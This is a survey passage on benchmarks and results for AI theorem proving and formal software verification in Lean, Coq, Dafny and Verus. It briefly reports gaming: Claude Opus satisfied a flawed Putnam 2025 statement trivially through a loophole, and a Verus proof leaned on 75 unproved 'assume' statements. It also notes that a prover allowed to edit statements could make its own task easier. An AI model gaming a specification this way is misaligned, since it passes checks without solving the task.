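The second property, which Lohn and Welleck describe as preserving the size of the list, is much stronger than that. It defines a permutation, so it is equivalent to the third property. The fourth follows from the others once they have also been proved for insertion sort, because a list of numbers has only one ordered permutation. With heaps, the first two properties are the hard ones to prove, and a model that can prove them for an algorithm has most of what it needs to prove the rest. The sorting group is therefore less varied than its size suggests.

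The fourth property is an example of program equivalence, meaning that two programs return the same result on every input. One program serves as the specification for the other, which is convenient when a simple, slow version already exists. But any mistake in that version becomes part of the specification. If `isort` dropped duplicates, a heapsort that did the same would pass.

*A Mathematical Benchmark for Inductive Theorem Provers* (Gauthier, 2023) presents a much larger suite built entirely from equivalences. Each of its 29,687 problems pairs two different programs for the same integer sequence, and many of the proofs need induction. Equivalence is also the natural property to prove after translating old code. *IRONPROOF* (2026) translates COBOL programs into Python and uses an SMT solver to check that the result behaves like the original. It proved equivalence for 92.3% of the programs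 that its developers had written or generated, but for only 52.6% of 291 programs from elsewhere. The latter figure falls to 39.9% when proofs that cover only a single execution are excluded.

### The 2024 scores

Lohn and Welleck tested two kinds of prover. GPT-4o wrote complete proofs and was scored by pass@32. ntp-ctx-1.3B, a small model (1.3 billion parameters) trained on Mathlib proofs, proposed one tactic at a time. Lean ran each tactic and returned the new proof state, and a best-first search chose which state to continue from.

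| System | Easy | Termination and sorting | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 32 attempts | 65 of 86 | 5 of 115 | 70 of 201 (34.8%) |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 67 of 86 | 8 of 115 | 75 of 201 (37.3%) |
| ntp-ctx-1.3B | 62 of 86 | 10 of 115 | 72 of 201 (35.8%) |

For refinement, GPT-4o received all 32 failed proofs in one prompt and wrote 16 new ones, then repeated this once with the latest failures. In a small trial, this worked better than making all 64 attempts independently.

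ntp-ctx-1.3B kept up with GPT-4o, which is striking for such a small model. Receiving the proof state after every tactic may have helped, since a proof generated all at once fails if any step is wrong. In one failed proof about heapsort, GPT-4 made fairly basic mistakes. It passed placeholders to lemmas that needed actual heaps, and it tried to generalize an induction over `MyHeap`, which is a type and not a variable.

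The results list 86 easy properties, but the composition table lists 110. Both total 201, so 24 properties must have moved from the easy group to the harder ones. These are probably the properties added in the last change to the data file on Hugging Face's *miniCodeProps* page, which is labeled "extra 24 properties from TIP". Lohn and Welleck identify the easy properties by their names, `prop_1` to `prop_86`, and count any other theorem whose name starts with `prop` as a sorting property. If the 24 additions had names outside that range, this rule would have put them in the sorting group whatever they were about.

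If that is right, even the low scores on the harder properties are slightly too high. Only 91 of the 115 would be about termination or sorting, and the five that GPT-4o proved could all be easy properties in the wrong group. The same could be true of the ten that the small model proved, although Lohn and Welleck mention some success on termination lemmas in separate tests with GPT-4 Turbo and other models. GPT-4o's score on the easy group would fall from 76% to between 59% and 64%.

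### Few scores since then

No miniCodeProps scores seem to have been published for models from 2025 or 2026. Newer papers cite the suite, as *FVSpec* (2026) does, but test models on other benchmarks. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which combines an 8-billion-parameter model with proof search, proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri. *VeriBench* (2026) cites a finding by Sosso and colleagues that Claude Code solves nearly all of CLEVER when given compiler feedback. Current models would probably also do well on the easy part of miniCodeProps, but the 2024 scores don't indicate how they would do on the rest.

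Developers of automatic solvers still use TIP's older problems. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) evaluates its tool partly on a set of 241 tasks that draws on the IsaPlanner and CLAM collections, and describes that set as a standard benchmark for automated induction.

### What the suite omits

The programs in miniCodeProps are functions translated from Haskell, most of them recursive, with no loops or mutable variables. A proof about a loop in Lean needs an invariant, as in Dafny, and a quantity that decreases on every pass. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) includes such a proof for a loop that handles up to 1,000 search targets. The decreasing quantity is the number of targets left, and the invariant limits the output's length after each target. *WybeCoder* (2026) turns VERINA's tasks into imperative ones with Dafny-style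 preconditions and postconditions. As the system made more calls to its model, nearly all its programs eventually passed their tests, but the share with a proof rose much more slowly.

The model never has to write a specification either. Lohn and Welleck point out that a person would still have to write the statement or check it. Many of the easy properties would make very weak specifications. For example, the theorem that `ins` makes a list longer by one does little to show that `ins` is correct, because a function that ignores `n` and puts a 0 at the front of the list also satisfies it.

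As in DafnyBench, the tasks come without a surrounding project. The harness gives the model every function and lemma that each statement depends on.

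## Proving lemmas inside real verification projects in Coq, Lean and Verus

A lemma in a working project depends on the code around it, whereas a miniCodeProps task is self-contained. The lemma usually refers to types and functions defined only in that project, in the project's own notation, and its proof may use lemmas from many other files. It also compiles only with particular versions of the proof assistant and its libraries. Benchmark designers have to decide how much of the project to show the model, and this decision can change the score as much as the choice of model does.

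### How much the surrounding project helps

Bayazıt and colleagues measured how the context in the prompt affects models' proofs in two Coq projects. hs-to-coq translates Haskell programs into Coq, and its theory of Haskell's base library supplied 187 theorems, such as the law that an equality test is symmetric. Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems whose networks can drop or reorder messages, supplied 579. Each model had one attempt per theorem and got no error messages. The prompt included everything above the theorem in its file, the statements from other files that the human proof relied on, both, or neither.

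| Model | hs-to-coq, both | hs-to-coq, neither | Verdi, both | Verdi, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.9% | 27.8% | 29.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 25.7% | 30.6% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek Prover V2 | 45.5% | 31.0% | 28.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43.9% | 25.7% | 25.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.5% | 16.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% |

In Verdi, the file helped most. o4-mini scored 30.6% with only the file and 21.4% with only a list of the statements that the human proof used. The file also contains complete earlier proofs, which may be why it helped more than the list.

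One Verdi lemma shows what a model can gain from its surroundings. Simplified and with new names, it comes right after a closely related lemma:

```coq
Lemma failed_known : forall net failed, reachable net failed ->
  forall n, In n failed -> In n (nodes net).
(* proof omitted *)

Lemma unknown_not_failed : forall net failed, reachable net failed ->
  forall n, ~ In n (nodes net) -> ~ In n failed.
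Proof.
  intros net failed H n Hnot Hin.
  apply Hnot. eapply failed_known; eauto.
Qed.
```

The earlier lemma states that every failed node belongs to the network. The later one is its contrapositive, that a node outside the network cannot have failed. Verdi's developers proved the later lemma from scratch by induction, in 29 tactics. o4-mini's proof uses the earlier lemma and takes four tactics, essentially the ones above. In Coq, `~ P` means that `P` leads to a contradiction, so `intros` can assume that `n` has failed, and `apply Hnot` then leaves only the claim that `n` is in the network to prove.

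Every model except GPT-4o-mini did well on short proofs, but most failures came on longer ones. Some of the longer Verdi proofs that models got right were identical to the originals, so the models had probably memorized them. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini was given a simple fact about comparing two lists to prove, went wrong at its first tactic, and then repeated the same `rewrite` over and over. Bayazıt and colleagues suspect that the low sampling temperature contributed but did not test this.

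The experiment also had to use Coq 8.10, from 2019, because most of hs-to-coq no longer compiles under recent releases of Coq. So the prompt had to specify whether to use `omega`, an arithmetic tactic that `lia` has since replaced.

### Coq provers from CoqGym to RAIN

Coq has the longest record of such tests. *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (2019) introduced CoqGym, which contains 71,000 human-written proofs from 123 projects and lets a prover work through them one tactic at a time. The paper also introduced ASTactic, a neural network that predicts the next tactic from the current goal and the available premises. ASTactic proved 12.2% of the test theorems, against 4.9% for Coq's built-in automation. Combined with external automatic provers, it reached 30.0%, which suggests that the network was good at breaking goals into parts that those provers could finish.

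*Rango* (Thompson, Saavedra and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger dataset, CoqStoq, with 196,929 theorems from 2,226 GitHub projects. The dataset's test set comes only from well-maintained projects. The paper's prover, also called Rango, works one tactic at a time too, but before each step it searches the project for lemmas and finished proofs relevant to the current goal and passes them to a fine-tuned language model. It proved 32.0% of the test theorems. Adding the finished proofs let it prove 47% more theorems, which fits the Verdi result.

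Rango searches for lemmas automatically and can miss a decisive one whose wording doesn't resemble the goal. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoRocq, a prover that leaves the search to the model. At each step, the model can try a tactic or send Coq a query, for example for every known lemma that matches a pattern. Using GPT-4.1, AutoRocq proved 48.0% of 1,717 lemmas in the test sets of both CoqGym and CoqStoq. Rango proved 41.6% of the same lemmas, well above its 32.0% on CoqStoq as a whole, so these lemmas must be easier than average and AutoRocq's real lead is about six points.

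Tu and colleagues also wanted lemmas that arise from checking ordinary code. They took 131 C programs from a verification competition and ran them through Frama-C, a tool that generates proof obligations much as Dafny does. This gave 641 Coq lemmas. The core of one of them is:

```coq
Theorem goal : forall i : Z,
  -9 <= i -> i <= 10 -> 100 <= i * i -> i = 10.
```

The real lemma has a second variable and several more hypotheses, most of them irrelevant. AutoRocq searched for lemmas comparing two products, found one about squares, and finished the proof in under three minutes after 48 failed tactics. A verification expert with a year of Coq experience took 20 minutes. About half of the 641 lemmas have more than 100 terms, compared with fewer than 1% of the CoqGym lemmas. AutoRocq proved 30.9% of the 641, and its success rate on a sample fell from 44% to about 30% when it could not search.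 Some of the rest may be unprovable, because a language model wrote the loop invariants behind many of the lemmas, and Tu and colleagues tested those invariants but did not prove them.

By October 2026 the scores were far higher. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their agent of the same name on 100 theorems drawn at random from CoqStoq's test set, with 30 minutes for each. The model searches the project, can read any file, writes a complete proof, runs Coq and revises. When Coq rejects a proof, RAIN gives the model the hypotheses and goal at the point of failure, which Coq's command line does not print. It also temporarily skips the failed branch to check later branches for errors, so the model can repair several at once.

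With the inexpensive model DeepSeek-v4-flash, RAIN proved 91 of the 100 theorems in a single run. PALM, an older system that repairs generated proofs by fixed rules, proved 61 of the 93 it could process, with 40 attempts at each. General coding agents came close to RAIN. Over ten runs with the same model, RAIN succeeded in 89.8% of attempts and Claude Code in 85.7%, though Claude Code cost about twice as much. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's agent Codex did slightly better than RAIN, at 94.7% against 92.7%. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-Flash, RAIN's rate was only 36.7%. The rise from Rango's 32% therefore seems to come more from better models that can browse a project and run Coq than from any special proof technique.

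RAIN probably wasn't just recalling published proofs, because it succeeded in 93.3% of attempts on 100 theorems from Parcas, a project that appeared online a month after the DeepSeek model's release. It did worse on theorems with long human proofs. In the CoqStoq sample, its success rate was 95.7% on the 89 theorems whose human proofs have at most 30 steps and 51.8% on the other 11. In one series of ten runs, the five theorems it never proved all came from the formal proof of the four-colour theorem, a mathematics project written in a very compact style of Coq.

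### VeriSoftBench: Lean projects with deep dependencies

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test in Lean. It contains 500 theorems from 23 repositories on compilers, type systems, cryptographic circuits and similar subjects. Every theorem must mention at least one definition from its own project, and the benchmark excludes theorems that a standard automatic tactic could prove.

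The model receives the definitions above the theorem in its file, plus one of two selections from the rest of the repository. The curated selection contains only the lemmas and definitions that the human proof uses and whatever those definitions depend on. The full selection contains every statement in the repository, or as many as fit, always including those the human proof uses. Both selections omit the proofs. The general models could submit eight proofs and repair each up to three times.

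| Model | Curated selection | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Finding the right lemmas is evidently only part of the difficulty, since even the best model failed on 59% of the tasks when it had them. But the selections omit the earlier lemmas in the same file, which a person working on the project would have. Xin and colleagues had to leave these in for a separate test on 100 of the theorems, because one prover, Aristotle, needs a project that compiles. Gemini proved 65% of those theorems with the earlier lemmas and 41% without them. This 24-point difference is far larger than the six-point difference between the curated and full selections.

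Theorems were also harder when their definitions rested on long chains of other definitions. The average theorem depends directly on about 12 items from elsewhere in its project, and on 38 when indirect dependencies are included. Gemini solved 38.0% of tasks with chains of up to three links and 21.1% of those with seven or more. These rates look too low given its overall rate of 41.0%, so only the trend is safe to use.

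### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to prove theorems in Lean, scored 5.6%, which is the main evidence that provers trained on mathematics do badly on software. This evidence is weak because the model was compared with much larger general models and, unlike them, got no external repair rounds. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the unfamiliar definitions, the long chains, the different kind of theorem or the limit of eight attempts caused the low score.

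In other comparisons, however, specialized provers did better than general models. Aristotle, which its developers present as a prover at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved 69% of the 100 theorems of which Gemini solved 65%. DeepSeek Prover V2 was trained on Lean proofs, but in the Coq study, with full context, it did slightly better on both projects than DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model of the same size. Without any context, it had the best score of the five models on hs-to-coq.

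AutoRocq's tests compare short lemmas that people wrote with long ones that a tool generated from C code, rather than mathematics with programs. Most of the provers, AutoRocq included, did worse on the generated lemmas. Tu and colleagues call the human-written lemmas, which come from CoqGym, mathematical, but the seven source projects include one on program logic and one on Huffman coding. Rango, which had been fine-tuned on CoqStoq, was the best of the older provers on the human-written lemmas but fell behind Copra, which uses an unmodified GPT-4.1, on the generated ones. Narrow training of any kind could explain why Rango fell behind.

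These results suggest that the reasoning carries over fairly well but habits of using a particular library do not. A competition theorem from PutnamBench uses no project definitions, so a model trained on such problems gets no practice at learning 38 new definitions before starting a proof.

### VeruSAGE-Bench: functions from Rust systems

Claude Opus 4.5, which solved less than a third of VeriSoftBench, solved 94% of a comparable suite for Verus. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) consists of 849 tasks extracted from eight verified Rust projects, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a controller for the cluster manager Kubernetes. In each task, the model must prove one function or lemma. Verus logs which definitions it uses to check a function, and a script collects these into a single file, so the model doesn't have to look for them. The file omits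 proofs but includes the statements of any helper lemmas that the human proof used.

The average system-verification task comes with 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in three earlier Verus suites. Loop invariants dominate the small-program suite DafnyBench but make up less than 2% of the human-written proof text in the system tasks, because system code has few loops. Induction, proof by contradiction and special solvers for bit operations matter more.

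The best results came from general coding agents that could run Verus without limit. Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% of the tasks this way, but only 3% of its successes came on the first run of Verus. Yang and colleagues also built an agent with more than 16 specialized components. This agent raised the older o4-mini from 17% to 41% but lowered Sonnet 4.5 to 67%, apparently because it forced the model to fix one small error at a time.

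Published figures for this suite vary. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, give the best result as just over 80%, a figure that predates the tests of Opus 4.5. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports results on only 560 of the tasks because its training data included the others.

For the 460 tasks whose human proofs use helper lemmas, Yang and colleagues made a second version with the lemmas removed, so that the model has to break the proof into steps itself:

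| Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 | Cost per task | Opus 4.5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 849 | 81% | $5.61 | 94% | $13.65 |
| The 460, without helper lemmas | 57% | $10.80 | 87% | $52.00 |
| The 58 of these from the Kubernetes controller | 19% | $11.50 | 41% | $96.30 |

With the lemmas, the two models had solved 71% and 92% of the 460. Without them, Opus's score fell by only five percentage points, but its runs cost much more, and one controller task was still unsolved when its run stopped after more than $500.

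The controller is hard because its proofs need inductive invariants, which are properties that every step of the system preserves. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 never reaches 7, but "the counter is not 7" is not inductive, because it holds at 5 and fails one step later. The proof needs a stronger property, that the counter is always even. Finding the stronger property is easy here but very hard for a state machine with 2,000 lines of specification. Sonnet 4.5 also struggled in projects that deliberately hide the bodies of definitions. It kept trying to see the bodies when the lemmas about those definitions would have been enough.

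Several differences could explain the gap between Opus 4.5's scores on the two suites. Verus passes much of the reasoning to a solver, and the VeruSAGE-Bench tasks keep the helper lemmas. But Opus still solved 87% without those lemmas, so I suspect the most important difference is that the model worked as an agent in VeruSAGE-Bench and could run the checker dozens of times.

 The RAIN results point the same way.

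In an experiment closer to real work, Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a file of ten lemmas from the Atmosphere operating system that had not yet been proved. It finished the file in 12 minutes for $11, after flagging five lemmas whose statements needed correction. One of these lemmas was that a sequence no longer contains its first element once that element is removed, which is false for the sequence 1, 1. The human experts agreed with all five corrections. Sonnet then completed 23 of 25 other unfinished proofs. In 17 cases where a partial human proof existed, it solved 16 when it could build on that proof, but only 6 from scratch.

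### The 123-library project

Verification in practice has moved beyond single lemmas. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing software on huge numbers of generated inputs, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is about 1.5 million lines per library, whereas the human proofs in VeruSAGE-Bench average 54 lines per task.

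The project avoided writing a separate specification for every library by using OSS-Fuzz's existing test programs, which are small and feed input to each library. Claude proved that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 such programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs concern the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but the model of the machine has to be right.

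This guarantee is valuable for security because attackers often use memory errors to break into systems, but it is a very weak specification of what a library should do. An image decoder that turned every picture black would satisfy it. The project shows that models can now produce proofs on a very large scale when one simple property fits every program, while VeruSAGE-Bench tests detailed properties that experts wrote for each function.

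### Work that the suites leave to people

In all these suites, someone has already decided what to prove. Removing the helper lemmas, as VeruSAGE-Bench does, tests whether a model can divide up one proof, but not whether it can divide a whole system into functions and lemmas whose statements fit together. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that current models are good at this. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions behind both.

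Antoneac and colleagues had Claude specify and verify a doubly linked list in Verus, in which every element points to both its neighbours. Claude's invariant had twelve parts, and the first version relied on 75 `assume` statements, which Verus accepts without proof. Over several rounds, in sessions of a couple of hours, a person pointed out what Claude had missed, and the count fell to 11. Some of the improvements came from design changes, such as making a helper function that may change the list state which fields it leaves alone, so that the caller's proof can still use them. The remaining assumptions all concern how following the pointers relates to reading the abstract list. A benchmark that supplied the finished invariant would not have tested most of this work.

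None of the suites tests maintenance either. Each task uses a fixed version of the code, but real code changes and its proofs have to change with it. A suite could take two successive versions of a project and ask the model to repair the proofs that broke. An obvious candidate would be hs-to-coq, which still uses a version of Coq from 2019. Cost matters more in maintenance, because a team might have to pay for a new proof every time someone edits a function. Proof length matters more too. Sonnet 4.5's successful proofs in VeruSAGE-Bench added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human proofs, often because the model spelled out steps that Verus could have found on its own.

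## Proving competition theorems: miniF2F and PutnamBench

A competition problem can be stated in a few lines of standard mathematics and has no surrounding project. Organizers choose problems that a good student can solve in an exam. Benchmarks built from these problems therefore test proof-writing almost in isolation. Provers now solve every problem in the two best-known benchmarks of this kind, miniF2F and PutnamBench.

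### miniF2F and its Dafny version

miniF2F appeared in 2021 and has 488 problems, half for validation and half for testing. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, count in each half 45 problems from the AMC and 15 from the AIME, two American school competitions, and 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rest come from school and undergraduate courses.

miniF2F is now too easy to distinguish strong provers. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) reports that the best prover solved 29.2% of the test problems in 2021 and 99.6% four years later. In July 2026, Mistral AI reported that *Leanstral 1.5*, a free model that uses only 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time, solved 100% of the problems in both halves of the benchmark.

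Some miniF2F problems were always easy for a solver. The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad is to show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 share no factor greater than 1. Bakšys and colleagues translated all 488 miniF2F problems into Dafny, which verifies this one with an empty proof, while a Lean proof by the Seed-Prover system takes more than a dozen lines. Dafny verified 95 of the 244 test problems (38.9%) with empty proofs. Lean's strongest automatic tactic, `grind`, proved 79.

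Claude Opus 4.6 raised the Dafny total to 153 problems (62.7%) in up to four attempts, each with three rounds of corrections. As with DafnyBench, problems that need no help inflate the score. Opus solved 58 (39%) of the 149 problems that Dafny could not verify alone.

The same model did better in Coq, where automation is weaker. Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) report in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* that it proved 198 of the 244 test problems, although standard automatic tactics prove only 53. Different set-ups probably explain much of the gap between Coq and Dafny. Opus worked as an agent with access to the compiler in Coq, but in Dafny it had a fixed number of short attempts and a library of only 174 lemmas, because Bakšys and colleagues wanted to test reasoning rather than library search.

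### Writing the PutnamBench statements

Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) wanted harder problems, so *PUTNAMBENCH* takes its problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates in which the median score is typically zero out of 120. The problems involve analysis, linear algebra and abstract algebra as well as school mathematics. The first release had 640 problems in both Lean and Isabelle, another proof assistant, and 412 of them were also in Coq. UT Austin's *PutnamBench* now lists 672 in Lean, including problems from later competitions and other additions.

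Two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the statements by hand over several months. A statement took about 25 minutes in each language, and a second person then spent about 10 minutes checking it. The team wrote the Lean version first and adapted it for the other two, which was sometimes difficult because the languages and their libraries differ. They could include few geometry or probability problems because the libraries had too little material on those subjects.

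The *PutnamBench* team wrote no proofs. This kept formal solutions out of models' training data, but it also meant giving up the best check on a statement, since people often notice errors in a statement only when they try to prove it. Within half an hour after Tsoukalas (2024) announced the suite on a Lean forum, a user found a mistake in a problem that the paper used as an example. The statement gave a definition as a default value for one of the theorem's arguments. Lean does not treat a default as binding, so the theorem also covered every other value of that argument. Another user found a problem about triangles in space whose statement made all their areas zero.

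### The proof of Putnam 1988 B1

The easiest problem in the suite is probably B1 from 1988. It is to show that every product of two integers greater than 1 can take the form xy + xz + yz + 1, with x, y and z positive. GPT-4o found a proof, which Tsoukalas and colleagues print. Slightly rewritten, it reads:

```lean
theorem product_form (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
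      x * y + x * z + y * z + 1 = a * b := by
  use a - 1, b - 1, 1
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · linarith
  · linarith
  · linarith
  · ring
```

The first line names the two numbers and the assumptions about them, `ha` and `hb`. `use` supplies values for `x`, `y` and `z`, which leaves four conditions to prove, and `refine` turns these into separate goals. `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, derives `0 < a - 1` from `ha` and `0 < b - 1` from `hb`, and proves `0 < 1` directly. `ring` then proves the equation by expanding both sides:

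$$(a-1)(b-1)+(a-1)+(b-1)+1=ab$$

The proof needs only one idea, the choice of values, and automatic tactics prove the rest. COPRA, a system that had GPT-4o propose one step at a time, first tried 1, 1 and ab − 1 in the Coq version. These make the right-hand side 2ab, so it had to choose again.

In March 2025 Tsoukalas gave several newer models one attempt at each problem in PutnamBench. OpenAI's o3-mini solved none of them. On B1 it chose the right values but wrote `use x, use y, use z` where Lean expects `use x, y, z`. Tsoukalas predicted that a general model able to revise its proofs after seeing Lean's errors could top the leaderboard.

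### Problems with an answer to find

About 60% of Putnam problems call for an answer, such as a number or a set, as well as a proof that it is right. miniF2F writes the answer into the theorem, which can change the problem considerably. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) gives the example of finding the minimum of x² − 2x + 1, which may become a proof that x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x. This statement reveals the answer, 0, and drops half the problem, because it doesn't require a proof that the expression ever equals 0. Without that requirement, a lower bound such as −5 could also be proved, even though it isn't the minimum.

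PutnamBench keeps the answer in a separate definition, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call a factored solution. In that style, the minimum problem would look like this:

```lean
noncomputable abbrev least_value : ℝ := sorry

theorem least_value_correct :
    IsLeast {y | ∃ x : ℝ, y = x ^ 2 - 2 * x + 1}
      least_value := by
  sorry
```

`IsLeast` means the value is in the set and nothing in the set is smaller. A tester can replace the first `sorry` with 0 and have the model write only the proof, or leave both `sorry`s for the model to fill in. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) call these versions Easy Mode and Hard Mode. They count 340 problems with a Hard Mode version among the 660 then in the suite, or about 52%.

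Hard Mode also needs a rule for what counts as an answer. If the problem is to find all numbers with some property, a model could define its answer as "the set of all numbers with that property", and Lean would accept a one-line proof that this is correct. On the forum, Adam Topaz showed how to do this for true-or-false questions by defining the answer to be the Riemann hypothesis and then proving the hypothesis equivalent to the answer. Tsoukalas acknowledged that the team had not tried to define an acceptable answer in general. A person or a program therefore has to inspect the answer itself.

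The first published scores avoid this difficulty because they are for Easy Mode. Tsoukalas confirmed that those tests used statements with the correct answers filled in. It is less clear whether the latest scores are also for Easy Mode. Manrique and colleagues count four systems that have reported solving all 672 problems, but do not specify whether these systems received the answers.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published what they believe was the first Hard Mode result. A general model worked out the answer in ordinary language and wrote it into the statement, and a specialized prover then attempted the proof. Together they solved 36 problems, 19 of which required finding an answer. General models got more than 80% of the answers right, but formal provers could prove fewer than 10% of the same problems. Finding the answer was evidently not the main obstacle, so supplying answers probably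 inflates the scores less than the number of supplied answers suggests. However, the answers to past Putnam problems are in print, and the models may have remembered some of them.

### From 1 problem to 672

| Date | System | Solved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o, 10 attempts | 1 of 640 |
| March 2025 | Self-Play Theorem Prover, 4,096 attempts | 8 of 657 |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 |
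| By November 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 |
| November 2025 | Aleph Prover | 500 of 660 |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 of 672 |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 |

PutnamBench scores rose most steeply in 2025. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports 49 problems solved by a large model trained to write Lean proofs. A few months later, Hilbert solved 462 with a system that combined a general reasoning model, a specialized prover, a search tool for Mathlib and feedback from Lean. *LEAP* (2026) gives a cleaner test of how much such a system adds, using the 12 problems of the 2025 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none in 128 attempts when it had to write each proof in one go. LEAP's own agent system, which builds a proof in steps and checks them, solved all 12 in two runs.

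Scores also depend heavily on how many tokens a model may use. Mistral AI gave Leanstral 1.5 eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem and varied the token limit per attempt. The model solved 44 problems with 50,000 tokens, 244 with 200,000, 493 with a million and 587 with four million. A PutnamBench score is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget. At the largest budget, Leanstral cost about $4 per problem. Mistral AI estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved almost as many problems, cost $300 or more per problem.

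Mistral AI also points out that some higher-ranked provers received proofs in ordinary language as guidance, so leaderboard positions reflect different conditions as well as different systems. The top of the leaderboard has already reached the maximum score. An open-source system described in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) also solved all 672 problems, but it solved only 251 of 304 in Lean-Eval, one of several newer and harder suites.

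### The Aleph Prover run

The company Logical Intelligence fine-tuned Aleph Prover to prove properties of code, and was surprised by how well it did on competition problems. Its *Aleph prover* (2026) describes the complete run, done in stages between November 2025 and August 2026. Aleph first attempted every problem with a limit of $100, then returned to the unsolved ones with limits of $300 and $1,000. In the final stage, it could spend another $500 on each of the last few.

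The figures for the first stage come from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), and those for the second and third come from later reports. The averages for the last four problems are rough estimates based on the difference between the January and August totals.

| Limit per problem | Solved | Average cost | Average time | Average proof length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | $23.39 | 2 h 48 min | 730 lines |
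| $300 | 137 | $168.20 | 13 h 34 min | 1,285 lines |
| $1,000 | 31 | $349.46 | 25 h 56 min | 1,887 lines |
| $500 more | 4 | about $1,080 | about 18 h | about 5,300 lines |
| All stages | 672 | $73.98 | 6 h 9 min | 924 lines |

The whole run cost $49,713.80. Individual proofs cost between 9 cents and $1,468.74 and ranged from 7 to 7,598 lines. Aleph broke problems into smaller results, and a typical proof contained about 18 lemmas and theorems.

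Logical Intelligence described the earlier results as a single attempt per problem, but this is very different from pass@1. Aleph called Lean 2,538 times per problem on average, and 37,061 times on one problem. The company also reran Aleph on the problems it had failed, with a larger budget, and adjusted the set-up after the first stage to favour more expensive models. The final score is a reasonable measure of what Aleph could do with repeated tries and a generous budget, but it isn't comparable with a model's first try.

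Aleph received the English problem along with the Lean statement. In 28 cases, about 4% of the suite, it detected a mismatch between the two and proposed a correction. Staff at the company checked each correction, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 28. Checking is essential because a prover that is allowed to edit the statement could make its own task easier.

The corrections also affect the reported costs, which include failed attempts except those made on a faulty statement before its correction. If Aleph had used up its earlier budgets on the first 27 of these problems, the omitted attempts would have cost around $6,300 and added about $9 to the average.

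Scores from before the corrections were measured on a slightly different suite, in which some statements may have been unprovable and others too easy. In a discussion between Spitters, Yuan and Myers (2025), Joseph Myers wondered whether, with provers approaching a perfect score, an unsolved PutnamBench problem had become a sign that its formal statement was wrong.

### Putnam 2025 in Coq

Coq has far fewer results than Lean. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o and COPRA each proved one of the 412 Coq statements, and two older automatic tools proved none. In 2026, Baudart and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt the 12 problems of the 2025 competition.

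Opus had tools for compiling files, searching libraries, testing individual tactics and checking that the finished proof matched the original theorem. One instance coordinated the work and started 141 others, most to prove a particular lemma or repair an error. The machine had no web access, and the first Lean solutions appeared after the model's training data ended.

Opus solved 10 of the 12 problems. This took 17.7 hours of computing, spread over about two days, and used about 1.9 billion tokens, at an estimated cost of $1,760. The first four problems took less than two hours, but the two it never solved used about 800 million tokens. More than 80 instances worked on one hard problem and more than 90 on another, and they often repeated the same approach.

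One of the ten successes, problem A3, was not a real solution at first. The problem concerns a game in which a player who cannot move loses. The Coq statement, machine-translated from Lean, allowed a strategy of never moving, which satisfied the theorem trivially. Opus found this loophole in just over an hour. When Baudart and colleagues asked it to close the loophole, it spent about nine hours on a stronger statement before concluding that the encoding was flawed. They then pointed it to a better Lean version, which it translated and proved in about an hour. Without that help, the result would have been 9 of 12.

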